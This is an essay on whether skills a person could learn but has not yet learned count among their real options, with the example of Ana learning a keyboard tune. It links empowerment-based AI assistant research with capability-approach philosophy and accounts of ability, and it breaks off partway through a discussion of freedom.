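# Whether learnable but unlearned skills count among a person's real options

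## The question and the ideas behind it

In research on artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much someone's actions can determine what happens next. It is high for a person who could bring about many different outcomes and low for a person whose actions make little difference. Several research groups have proposed AI assistants designed to increase the empowerment of the people they help. Such an assistant needs a rule for counting a person's options, which are the outcomes the person can bring about if they choose to. The rule is hard to write for options that depend on learnable skills, meaning skills the person lacks now but could acquire with practice or teaching.

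Ana owns an electronic keyboard but cannot play it. With regular practice, she could learn one simple tune in time for a family party in a few weeks. Is playing the tune among her options today? One reason to say no is that she would fail if she tried this evening. But if she decided this evening to start practising, she would probably be able to play it at the party, and only her own decision stands in the way, which is a reason to say yes. Ana is worse placed than a pianist but better placed than someone with no keyboard and no free evenings, so a rule that treats her exactly like either of them needs justification.

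### Where the idea of empowerment came from

The idea dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a general-purpose motive for animals and robots. The designer of an artificial agent normally writes a scoring function that ranks situations for one task and is of little use for the next. The three researchers wanted a single function that would work for any body in any surroundings. In the board game Othello, one of their examples, a player should prefer positions that leave more moves available, other things being equal. *Empowerment*, their companion paper from the same year, adds the examples of sugar around a bacterium, social status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account. Each lets its owner do more things, whatever the owner turns out to want. The researchers' motto was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

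Empowerment depends on how many different results an agent's actions can produce, so an agent with a hundred possible actions that all end the same way has none. In the simplest simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an endless grid either stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. After one step it could be in any of 5 cells, after two steps in any of 13, and after five steps in any of 61. An immovable box lowers the number of possible results for an agent near it by blocking some routes, while a box the agent can push raises the number, because the agent can also control where the box ends up.

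The number of steps in that simulation is the measure's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts outcomes. The horizon matters a good deal for Ana, because a horizon of one evening ends before the party.

Empowerment concerns what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open and no plan to buy one. Ana's keyboard seems similar, except that almost anyone who owns a corkscrew can already use it.

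### Why give an assistant this aim

Because empowerment is a number, a machine can calculate it for someone else. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed robots that act to preserve and increase the empowerment of the people around them. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but doesn't harm the robot. The robot's best position is in front of the beam, where its body shields the person and lets them walk past. The robot does this without being told where the person wants to go or trying to find out.

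The main attraction of raising empowerment is that the assistant doesn't need to know the person's goal. Other methods of assistance usually infer the goal from the person's behaviour and then help with it, and the inference can be wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a simulation where heavy blocks hemmed in a person on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. When it inferred the goal from a short list of two candidates, one of them correct, the person reached the goal in every trial. The person succeeded half the time when the assistant treated every cell as a possible goal, and 55% of the time when the short list left out the true goal. Inference typically failed because the assistant pushed a block onto the cell the person wanted, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no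 more information about the goal. An assistant that raised empowerment instead succeeded in every trial, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for inference from the short list that included the true goal.

Later work has applied the idea in harder settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a cooperative cooking game, and compares the assistant to a parent who equips a child to make decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies it to programming, with a language model that writes the predictable stretches of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred this model to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

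An assistant of this kind would only try to widen the range of things Ana could do, so it would not need to know whether she wants to play at the party or would rather sleep in the evenings.

### What the assistant has to assume about the person

The assistant can therefore help Ana without information about what she wants, but it still needs information about what she can do. Salge and Polani list this among the difficulties of their proposal, since the robot must have a model of the person's possible actions and of what those actions can achieve. Du and colleagues' assistant used a model in which the person could step into any free neighbouring cell, which is harmless for walking on a grid.

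The same kind of assumption causes trouble at a keyboard. Ana can physically press any key, so the sequences she could press tonight include the tune, note for note and in time. A model of Ana that lists only her possible movements would therefore count the tune among tonight's options, along with most of the piano repertoire, whereas a model built from how she actually behaves would leave all of these pieces out.

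Researchers have made versions of both choices. The classic measure is based on the behaviour that would give the person the most influence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that this best case is used to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do. Myers and colleagues instead use the person's actual behaviour and call the result effective empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure how likely a person would be to reach each of many possible goals if they pursued it. Their system does not estimate which goals people actually have, but its designers must supply a model of how people with a given goal behave, including their errors.

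Whichever of these one prefers, one must also choose whether to model skills as changing over time. A fixed-skill model assumes that a person's skills never change. It may describe Ana as able or unable to play, but the description will be the same on the day of the party. A learner model treats her skill as a state that practice raises and disuse may lower.

Neighbouring research has modelled how skill changes. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated novice picks actions almost at random, and a more skilled learner's choices cluster around the best one. Success and failure at the task each have some probability of changing the learner's skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a person who does some tasks and hands the rest to an AI. Doing tasks builds the person's skill, and delegating them lets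 it drift back towards a default level.

There is some evidence that the wrong assumption does damage. Methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour tend to assume that the behaviour follows an unchanging pattern, and *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that this assumption is harmful when the person is still learning. The result applies to Ana's case only by analogy, because it concerns guessing goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid. But the analogy is close, since in both cases the machine treats someone who is still learning as if they had finished.

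Work on empowerment has mostly set learning aside. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an agent can gain empowerment by moving to a better part of the world or by changing its own senses and means of acting. Practising a tune is rather like changing one's means of acting. However, their experiments on such changes used simulated evolution, where improvement comes from selecting better designs and no individual practises anything. Salge and colleagues state that empowerment does not consider the learning process and simply assigns a value to each state of the world. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on artificial agents, also separates learning skills from empowerment, which it treats as the number of skills the agent can execute from its current position. Applied to Ana, that measure would not count the tune until she had learned it.

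An assistant might use a learner model to estimate that Ana needs twenty hours of practice and would very likely succeed. Deciding how much the tune should count today, before she starts practicing, would take more than that estimate.

### A missing skill is unlike a missing tool

Other things could keep Ana from playing. She might lack a tool, such as a working power supply for the keyboard. She might lack permission, because her landlord forbids music after eight. Or she might lack information, such as which song her grandmother would like. Somebody else can supply any of these, perhaps in an afternoon, and a person who already had the skill could then play.

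Nobody can give Ana a skill. She has to build it by practising, which takes weeks, may not work, and may need upkeep afterwards. Information is the closest thing to a skill that someone could give her, but it isn't enough. An assistant could send her the notes in a second, and she would know which keys to press and in what order, but she still couldn't play. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a related distinction between the faculties that make training possible, the ability that training produces, and that ability together with the outside conditions for using it.

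The distinction matters for reading the experiments, which mostly show assistants removing obstacles. Du's assistant moved blocks. In a test by Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a locked door kept a person from part of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, even though it did not know where the person was heading. But the person could already walk and needed only an open door. Heitzig and Potham's only remark on teaching, repeated in the 2026 paper, is their "intuition" that such a system would also teach people useful skills. They support this with no proof or experiment. Others share the intuition. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support human agency, includes encouragement of learning because learning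 helps people shape the future, and links this to empowerment. Whether a particular measure of empowerment supports the intuition depends on how it treats a skill before anyone has learned it.

### Three answers and three courses of action

An unlearned skill's credit is the share of a full option that a measure gives it, from 0 to 1. One answer to the question about Ana is to give the tune full credit, as if she were already a pianist, because she has the instrument, the time and the aptitude, and the rest is up to her. Another is to give it no credit, because options are for using, and Ana would have nothing to play if the family moved the party to tonight. The third is partial credit, so that the tune counts for something today and for more as she gets closer to playing it. Most people would probably find this the natural view, but it needs the most detail, because somebody has to specify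 what determines the share, whether that is her chance of success, the hours it would take, or perhaps how likely she is to practise at all.

The assistant can teach Ana in short lessons until the party, take control of the keyboard and play the tune whenever she asks, or leave her alone, in which case she may or may not practise by herself.

Playing the tune for Ana raises a separate difficulty, because whether this gives her an option depends on which outcome is counted. Du and colleagues describe a person facing a corridor full of heavy objects, where a robot could get them to the far end either by clearing a path or by carrying them. Similarly, an assistant that plays on request immediately gives Ana the option of having the family hear the tune, but not the option of playing it herself. Choosing which of these outcomes to count is part of deciding what the assistant is for.

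The credit affects the assistant's choice because this kind of assistant favours whatever raises the count, and full credit cannot be raised. If Ana's tune has full credit before she has touched a key, learning it adds nothing to her score. If it has no credit, learning it adds a whole option, provided that the assistant's horizon reaches the party and its model allows for her to improve. Under a model that treats her as permanently unable to play, even good lessons look like wasted time, and the only way to have the tune at the party is for the assistant to play it for her.

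## Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Economists and philosophers had to decide how to count people's options before designers of AI assistants did. In the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen pioneered, researchers compare lives and societies by what each person is able to do and be, rather than by income or reported satisfaction. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) gives separate names to a talent, a skill and a real opportunity, which offers a fairly direct way to classify Ana's tune.

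### Where Ana fits

Nussbaum defines basic capabilities as the innate faculties that make later development and training possible. Ana has those a beginner at the keyboard needs, such as hearing, memory and control of her fingers. Internal capabilities are trained or developed traits and abilities. Nussbaum's running example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose internal capabilities include her skill at sewing. Ana will not have the internal capability to play her tune until she learns it. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the social, political and economic conditions in which the person can choose to use it.

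Ana cannot have the combined capability to play the tune, however good her keyboard is and however many evenings she has free, because a combined capability includes an internal one, which she lacks. Nussbaum discusses a similar case in some Indian states, which are open to anyone who wants to take part in politics but are terrible at providing the education and health care that would enable poor people to do so. She concludes that the people left out have neither the internal nor the combined capability, although the society has done some things right. Similarly, Ana's keyboard and free evenings are worth having but do not yet give her the option of playing the tune.

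Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, treats ability and opportunity as things a person can have in any combination. A skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum who has only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal to build with has the ability to build a house but not the opportunity. Brune has easy access to sturdy materials but little idea what to do with them, which is roughly Ana's position. Brune adds that both ability and opportunity come in degrees. A measure of ability could therefore rise as Ana gets the first few bars right, but it would record ability she had already trained, and she would have almost none before her first practice session.

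Gasper's *What Is the Capability Approach?* (2006) makes a very similar distinction with the plainer labels "potentials", "skills" and "options". An option here is an outcome the person can attain, given their abilities and surroundings. Gasper observes that everyday English mostly uses "capability" for skills, while Sen uses it for options, and that Sen's vocabulary does not make the difference clear. The ambiguity would explain why a piano teacher might call Ana capable of playing the tune because she has the potential to learn it, while the cousin deciding whether to put her on the party programme says she isn't.

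On these definitions, an unlearned skill is not something the person is really able to do. Translated into credit, that is zero.

### Whether anyone owes her lessons

Basic capabilities still matter to Nussbaum, who describes them as exerting a claim to be developed and uses images of waste and starvation for societies that leave them undeveloped. A child who could learn to read but has no school lacks the capability to read, and that lack is what is wrong. If reading already counted among the child's options because it was learnable, the child would seem to have lost nothing. The case for schools therefore depends on counting an unlearned skill as less than a full option.

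A skill may not count among a person's real options even though someone owes that person help learning it. For example, reading is not yet a real option for a child who could learn to read but hasn't, and that is why someone owes the child lessons.

The claim does not extend to everything a person could learn. Nussbaum imagines a child whom nobody has taught to whistle *Yankee Doodle Dandy* while standing on her head. That ability is harmless and probably has some basis in human nature, but it isn't important enough that failing to teach it wrongs the child. Human beings may also be born with a capacity for cruelty, which is better left undeveloped. People have the potential for a great many abilities, and somebody has to judge which are worth developing. Brune likewise argues that a country short of resources should set up primary schools before schools for ventriloquists.

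Where Ana's tune falls depends on how one describes it. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that a decent government must secure for every citizen up to some threshold, and one of them includes being able to produce musical works of one's own choice. Described as learning to make music, what Ana wants has a fair claim to support, perhaps through music lessons in public schools. Playing one particular tune at one particular party seems to have little more claim than whistling upside down. The list is deliberately abstract, and Nussbaum leaves most of the detail to each nation's constitutional law, so it doesn't settle which description to use.

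Gasper reports Mozaffar Qizilbash's objection that people build some of their capacities by their own efforts, so lacking a capability does not automatically give someone a claim on others. If Ana had been offered free lessons for a year and skipped them all, she would be just as unable to play, but she would have weaker grounds for complaint.

How much help people should get is also separate from how talented they are. Nussbaum warns against any theory that would give people more because they were born with more talent, and holds that those who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. This is a problem for one natural form of partial credit, which counts an unlearned skill in proportion to the person's chance of mastering it. That chance might predict well who will end up able to play, but using it to decide who should get lessons could get the priority backwards, since a slow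 learner may have the stronger claim.

All of these claims concern what governments owe their citizens. A designer who wanted to apply them to an assistant would need a further argument that the assistant, or the company behind it, owes Ana anything. Even without that argument, the designer could borrow the distinction and keep one figure for what Ana can do now and another for what it would be important to help her become able to do. A single credit for an unlearned skill has to represent both, and setting it to zero is sensible only as a measure of what she can do now.

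### Skills that come and go

Nussbaum says the distinction between internal and combined capabilities "is not sharp", because people typically acquire an ability through some kind of functioning (the approach's word for actually doing or being something) and may lose it if they have no opportunity to use it. Brune likewise allows that abilities can disappear after a long enough time without external opportunities to use them.

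Ana's case shows how the conditions for acquiring a skill get mixed up with the conditions for using it. She needs the keyboard for both, because she will learn to play by playing, badly at first. Suppose her landlord bans music altogether. A trained pianist in the same flat would immediately lose the combined capability but keep the skill for some time, whereas Ana would lose her means of acquiring it.

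The boundary between basic and internal capabilities is also blurred. Nussbaum notes that nutrition and experience before birth already shape a child's faculties, so even a newborn has very early internal capabilities rather than pure potential. Ana, as an adult, presumably has much more, including years of hearing music and perhaps quick fingers from typing.

This doesn't make playing the tune a present option for Ana, who clearly lacks the skill before her first practice session. Someone who played well at twelve but hasn't touched a piano for twenty years would be a much harder case, because it is unclear how much of the ability is left and how quickly the rest would return.

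How a person acquired a skill can also matter to how one classifies it. A reader commenting on the philosopher Robeyns's (2014) blog post *Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1* asked whether a child's confident personality is an internal capability or the product of a loving home, which is an external circumstance for an infant. The reader wondered whether one should sort the internal from the external at a single point in a person's life and ignore how they got there. Robeyns replied that an analyst could do this simply or in a much more sophisticated way, and that the approach is a toolbox that requires judgement, not an algorithm. That answer seems right for a scholar studying unequal childhoods, but it is less helpful to someone building an assistant, who has to supply an algorithm.

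### When somebody else supplies the ability

An assistant that played the tune for Ana would give her the use of its skill without teaching her to play. In her chapter, Nussbaum comes closest to this case when she discusses people with cognitive disabilities. She wants them to have the same capabilities as everyone else, even though a surrogate may have to exercise some of these for them. If a person cannot develop enough ability to choose on her own, the surrogate may supply part of the internal capability, for instance by voting on her behalf.

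It would be easy to conclude from this that a borrowed ability is as good as one's own. But the condition is that the person is unable to develop the ability, and Ana is able to. Nussbaum also insists on teaching where teaching is possible: a society that fails to develop the mind of a child with Down syndrome through suitable education is not treating the child in keeping with the child's dignity. She favours policies that support people's agency over policies that treat them as passive recipients of benefits. The surrogate's role is to supply what education can't. By extension, an assistant that played for someone whose hands could never learn would have a better claim to have given that person an option than one that played for Ana. (It is an extension, because Nussbaum is writing about the ability to choose, and fingering is something else.)

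Borrowed abilities are also easier to lose. Nussbaum takes the idea of capability security from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, who argue that people need to be able to count on having a capability in the future. When Vasanti depended on a loan from her brothers, they could demand the money back at any time or turn her out of the house. A later loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, was secure as long as she worked regularly and made the payments. If Ana's family can hear the tune only while she subscribes to an assistant, her position is closer to Vasanti's when she owed her brothers money. A skill of her own would need some upkeep, but no supplier could withdraw it.

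### Children, adults and choice

Nussbaum thinks the right political goal for adults is capability, not functioning. Sen illustrates the difference with two people who are eating nothing, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but only the person who is fasting could eat. A government that cares about capability should therefore make it possible for adults to live healthily or practise a religion, and let them decide whether to do so.

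Nussbaum makes an exception for children, accepting that the state may require some functioning of them, as in compulsory education, because they need it to develop adult capabilities. A school may reasonably make a seven-year-old practise reading, even though Ana, as an adult, may leave her keyboard in its box.

Gasper notes that a policy of letting people make their own mistakes does not suit children but becomes more relevant as they learn and mature. As children's capabilities develop, so does their ability to decide what is worth learning. A five-year-old and a fifteen-year-old who refuse to practise the piano both lack the skill, but the fifteen-year-old's refusal deserves more weight. An assistant for children would need to model their growing ability to make such choices as well as their growing ability to play the piano.

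Robeyns (2016) explains in *Capabilitarianism* that the usual rule of putting capabilities ahead of functionings assumes that people have the capacity to make their own choices. The exception is when there is strong reason to believe that someone lacks this capacity, in which case others should support the person in choosing or choose for them. According to Robeyns, all capability theorists accept that for infants the focus should be mainly on functionings.

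Robeyns argues that the reasons for guiding children also apply to some extent to competent adults, who often choose badly out of impulse or habit. A state that offers generous welfare rights may also ask recipients to learn certain skills in return, such as reading and writing or a language that gives them access to a job. Nussbaum rejects this kind of pressure on adults because she values choice.

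The argument from reciprocity doesn't apply to Ana's tune, since no welfare state depends on it. The argument from impulse and habit applies a little better, because she may sincerely want to play and still spend every evening on her phone. But it would support at most a reminder, and training an adult who doesn't want to be trained would need a much stronger defence.

### Feasible by when?

Unlike Nussbaum, Sen does not divide capability into basic, internal and combined kinds. In the wording Nussbaum quotes, he defines a person's capability as "the alternative combinations of functionings that are feasible for her to achieve." This definition does not specify whether Ana's tune has to be feasible tonight or only by the party.

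Readers of Sen have filled the gap in opposite ways. Brune takes capability to cover what a person could realise at a particular time, so the tune would not be among Ana's capabilities tonight. Gasper complains that the concept "lacks an explicit time-dimension" and, for a person's own well-being, takes it to refer implicitly to the rest of their life. That would include the tune, but also everything else Ana might manage to learn by old age.

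Ordinary usage within the capability approach seems to favour the longer view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes capabilities as doings and beings that people can achieve if they choose, and gives being educated, which takes time, as an example alongside travelling. Gasper observes that health and education may be the most central capabilities, and that both involve long processes.

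An obvious repair is to attach a date to any claim about what someone can do. Ana cannot play the tune by tonight but can play it by the party, and both statements can be true. Someone still has to choose which date counts, or say how much the later option is worth compared with an immediate one. Gasper quotes Brandolini and D'Alessio, who suggest that different functionings may need different time horizons, and that the probability of achieving them matters as well as the possibility. Six weeks is a sensible horizon for learning a simple tune, but it would make becoming a doctor look impossible.

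Even with a date attached, it is hard to find out what is feasible. Gasper cites Joshua Cohen's worry about a science teacher who might have stuck with physics or tried acting. Nobody, including the teacher, knows how either would have gone, and Cohen doubts that there has to be a definite answer. Researchers usually get around such problems by inferring capability from behaviour. Nussbaum, for example, treats high turnout in Gujarat as evidence that people there are able to take part in politics, while noting that someone fully able to vote might choose not to. But there is no such behaviour to observe for a skill that someone hasn't learned yet. Gasper concludes that one has to make simplifying assumptions, perhaps by considering a representative person instead of the actual one. In Ana's case this would mean asking how long adult beginners usually take.

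### Why combinations matter

Sen defines capability as the combinations of functionings that a person could have together. This matters for unlearned skills because learning one uses up time that could have gone into learning another.

Suppose Ana has 2,000 free hours, which is an hour a day for about five and a half years. There are 20 skills she could learn, such as playing the piano properly, speaking Portuguese or welding, and each takes 500 hours. For every skill on the list, the answer to "could she learn this?" is yes. But she has time for only four. The number of different sets of four she could choose is

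(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,845.

Giving each skill full credit separately treats it as something Ana could have or lack regardless of the others. That gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, compared with 4,845 sets. In bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the 4,845 sets come to about 12.2 and the 1,048,576 combinations to 20.

The figure of 4,845 assumes that Ana uses all her hours. If she is also free to stop early, the smaller sets count too, including the set with no new skills in it, and the total becomes 6,196. Counted in this way, her possibilities grow with the time available:

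| Hours available | Most skills she can learn | Possible sets of new skills | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 21 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 211 | 7.7 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 6,196 | 12.6 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

The skill-by-skill count is therefore correct for someone with 10,000 hours available, which is more than 27 years at an hour a day. For Ana, it is right about each skill taken alone, but the total is wrong because it counts the same hours towards every skill.

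Partial credit does not automatically fix this. One could give each skill a credit of one fifth, so that the 20 skills add up to four, the number Ana can learn. But the total would also be four for someone with a one-in-five chance of learning all 20 skills and a four-in-five chance of learning none, whose prospects are very different from hers. Credits assigned to skills one at a time leave out which skills exclude each other and how Ana's options change once she starts learning. If she spends her first 500 hours on the piano, only the 969 of the original 4,845 sets that include piano are still open to her.

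Real skills take different amounts of time to learn, and some make others faster to learn. Brune cites work by James Heckman and Chase Corbin in which abilities reinforce one another as they form. Nussbaum discusses Wolff and De-Shalit's similar idea of a fertile functioning, which tends to promote other capabilities, and says education often plays this role. Suppose one of Ana's 20 skills, perhaps learning how to study, would halve the time needed to learn each of the others to 250 hours. She could then learn that skill and six more. If she uses all her time, she has 27,132 sets that include the fertile skill and 3,876 that don't, for a total of 31,008, or 14.9 bits. Counting skills individually would give the fertile skill no more weight than any of the other 19.

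Nussbaum would probably object to all of these totals, because she holds that the important capabilities differ in quality and can't be reduced to a single numerical scale without distortion. The count of 4,845 does distort, since it treats learning to read and learning to whistle upside down as interchangeable. It shows how much a skill-by-skill count exaggerates what is feasible, but not which sets are worth having. Gasper notes that some of Sen's interpreters build value into the definition of capability, so that opportunities a person has no reason to want add nothing to it. If Ana has reason to value only five of the 20 skills, she has just five sets of four to choose from.

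## What it means to say that a person can do something

All of those counts depend on a judgement about what Ana can do, and "can" has several easily confused meanings, which philosophers have been distinguishing since Aristotle.

### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, distinguishes three senses in which someone is "a knower". Any human being is a knower, because humans are the kind of creature that can have knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense. Someone who is using that knowledge to recognise a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense.

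The untaught person and the grammarian both have a potential, but the untaught person has to change through repeated instruction to realise it, while the grammarian can use the knowledge at will unless something outside prevents it. Using the knowledge isn't really a change. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd to say that building a house alters the builder.

A pianist on the bus home is like the grammarian, and only needs to reach a piano. Ana is already sitting at a keyboard, but she would have to change before she could play the tune. In an earlier chapter of the same work (*De Anima* in Latin), Aristotle describes having knowledge as one kind of actuality, and compares unused knowledge to sleep. The pianist on the bus therefore has something that Ana lacks, even though neither is playing.

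This makes it harder to interpret a credit between 0 and 1. On de Haas's reading of Aristotle, the stages of knowledge are separate steps in a logical order more than degrees of one thing. If so, Ana does not have a small amount of what the pianist has. A designer could still give her tune a credit of 0.4, but the number would have to describe her prospects, not her ability. Aristotle's first stage doesn't help choose the number, because every human being is in it, including newborns.

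The philosopher Anthony Kenny (2013) defines the intellect as the capacity to acquire and exercise intellectual abilities, such as the mastery of a language. One of the Gifford Lectures, a series at Scottish universities, defines the mind in nearly the same way, as "a capacity for capacities". By this definition, babies have minds before they do anything intellectual.

A capacity to acquire abilities is much less specific than the abilities themselves. Kenny, in *To Mind via Syntax*, reports the linguist Noam Chomsky's point that a child cannot be born knowing English, since the same child could equally learn Japanese. If learnable skills counted fully as options, a newborn would already have the option of speaking every language. Kenny also warns against confusing a capacity with its physical basis. A thermostat's ability to regulate the temperature is not made of parts that fit together,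 as the thermostat itself is. Ana's fingers are likewise distinct from the ability to play.

### Which facts to hold fixed

The philosopher David Lewis's account of "can" offers a different explanation of why both answers about Ana sound right. It comes from his 1976 paper "The Paradoxes of Time Travel". Garrett and Joaquin (2026), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, trace all later philosophical discussion of time travel to that paper, but its account of "can" also applies to ordinary cases. To say that someone can do something is to say that their doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts.

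Lewis's example is speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis's larynx and nervous system would allow it, so relative to the facts about them, he can speak Finnish. But he never learned the language, so he can't speak it relative to a larger set of facts that includes this one.

In the same way, Ana can play the tune relative to the facts about her hands, her hearing and her keyboard, but she can't once we include her lack of training. Either statement is acceptable as long as nobody switches between them mid-argument. Ana's hands are fine, so she can play the tune in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that her family can ask her to play it tonight.

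The account also explains why adding a date helps, since Ana's lack of training tonight is compatible with her playing at the party.

An assistant, however, has to act on one answer. In an article for the same special issue, Brian Garrett reports James Van Cleve's complaint that, on Lewis's account, a man menaced by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, with no further answer to whether he can escape. In conversation, people usually know which facts are relevant. A measure of empowerment is computed outside any conversation, so its designer has to choose the facts in advance. A designer who models only Ana's possible movements has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to leave out her training.

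Garrett has another, more damaging objection. Lewis seems to mean logical compatibility, but it is logically possible for a person who has never learned Finnish to speak it, and for Ana to press all the right keys tonight by accident. If compatibility were enough, she could play the tune even when we count her lack of training among the relevant facts.

### Luck, control and opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two cases from Kenny. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Someone with a pack of cards can pick out, on request, a card that is either red or black, but can't pick out a red one on request. The first person may hit the bull and the second may pick a red card, but neither has control over whether that happens.

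Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll one. Intentional ability requires some control over the result. Suppose Ana's tune has 25 notes and she presses keys at random, using only the eight keys that appear in it. Even ignoring the rhythm, her chance of playing it is one in 8^25, or about one in 38 billion trillion. She has the simple ability to play the tune but not the intentional ability.

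On a popular account of control, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Ana would fail if she tried to play the tune tonight, so the account correctly implies that she can't. But a good golfer who misses an easy putt also tried and failed, and presumably had the ability to make it. Romy Jaster allows for bad luck by counting a person as able to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. This suits a learner fairly well. Ana's success rate is practically zero before she starts practising, but she might get through the tune once in twenty attempts after a week and in most attempts after a month.

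Whether a person can do something depends largely on which situations are relevant, though, as the distinction between general and specific ability shows. The encyclopedia gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability to serve, and serving is one of her options. When she is miles from any court, she has only the general ability. Specific ability is close to Nussbaum's combined capability.

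Ana has the equipment but not the training, the reverse of the stranded tennis player's situation. On the view that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity, Ana has neither kind of ability, because she has only the opportunity.

John Maier explains the two in the opposite order. He starts with options and explains a general ability as a particular pattern of options across different circumstances. This approach suits anyone who wants to count options, but the range of circumstances needs a limit. If it included circumstances in which Ana has already practised for six weeks, she would have the general ability to play the tune now, and by the same reasoning the general ability to do surgery. The circumstances should therefore vary the room, the instrument and the time of day but leave Ana's training as it is. Kadri Vihvelin's notion of a narrow ability already has such a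 limit, because narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal constitution, which six weeks of practice would change in Ana.

Varying the circumstances is still useful once Ana has started learning. Simon Kittle distinguishes abilities that a person can exercise in a wide range of conditions from those she can exercise only in a narrow range. After three weeks Ana may be able to play the tune slowly in her bedroom, but not at a party with forty relatives watching. An assistant that tested her only at home would overestimate what she could do at the party.

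### The combination lock

Michael Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, imagines being trapped in a cell with a combination lock on the door. Nothing prevents the prisoner from pressing any series of digits, including the correct one, 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. Pressing those digits is the same act as opening the lock. Yet if the prisoner were therefore at liberty to open it, the captors would not have imprisoned anyone.

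Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues recently proposed that a person can do something if there is some "practically available" action such that, if they tried it, they would do the thing. Pressing the seven digits looks available, in which case the prisoner can open the door. To avoid this mistaken result, one would have to say that the action is unavailable to someone who doesn't know it is the right one. The encyclopedia notes that the theory doesn't independently explain what makes an action practically available, so it can't settle whether the prisoner can open the door.

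Ana at her keyboard resembles the prisoner at the lock, because both can press every key they need but can't produce the right sequence on purpose.

But the prisoner needs only information. If a friend shouted seven digits through the door, the prisoner would walk out, whereas Ana could have the notes and still be unable to play. Garnett therefore treats ignorance and physical incompetence as separate obstacles.

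Some philosophers would say that this exaggerates the difference. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to do something is knowing that a certain way is a way to do it. Carlotta Pavese and Bob Beddor argue that skill, too, is knowledge of facts. If they are right, Ana's missing skill is missing knowledge, like the combination. Others reply that a skill takes practice to develop and maintain, while knowing seven digits usually does not. A retired ski instructor who can no longer ski but can still teach others also seems to have the knowledge without the ability. The dispute is unresolved, but it makes little practical difference to Ana, because even if she lacks a kind of knowledge, nobody can tell it to her in an afternoon.

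A lucky success would also leave the prisoner and Ana in different positions. A prisoner who hit on the right digits by chance and noticed which they were could open that door from then on. If Ana got through the tune by a fluke, she, like the darts player, could not expect to do it again.

The two cases are most alike when there is plenty of time. A seven-digit lock has 10 million combinations. At five seconds each, trying them all would take about 579 days without sleep, or a little over three years at twelve hours a day. A patient prisoner who knows that the code has seven digits, and whose lock permits unlimited attempts, is certain to get out within four years. The lock is good enough to hold someone for a week, but useless for a ten-year sentence. Whether the prisoner "can open the door" depends on how soon it has to open, as it does with Ana and her tune, although Ana's method is much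 quicker and less certain.

### Is Ana unfree, or only unable?

Someone might accept all this and still say that Ana is free to play the tune tonight. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that people who are too poor, ignorant or feeble to use a legal right still have the liberty it gives them, even though that liberty is worth nothing to them. John Rawls likewise held that poverty and ignorance reduce the worth of a person's liberty, not the liberty itself.

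*Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) describes a more physical version of this view, developed by Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. For them, how free a person is depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents the person from making. By this standard, Ana is as free to play the tune as a concert pianist in the same chair, and lessons would not make her any freer. An assistant that counted options this way would have as little reason to teach her as one that gave learnable skills full credit.

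In the 2007 paper, Garnett argues that inability does limit freedom. The main argument concerns counting, so it also applies to measures of empowerment. Saying that someone has more or less freedom of movement or speech requires some way of adding up particular freedoms. But one can always divide an action more finely. Raising an arm could be one freedom, or one for each centimetre or millimetre. Without a natural place to stop dividing, everyone would count as infinitely free.

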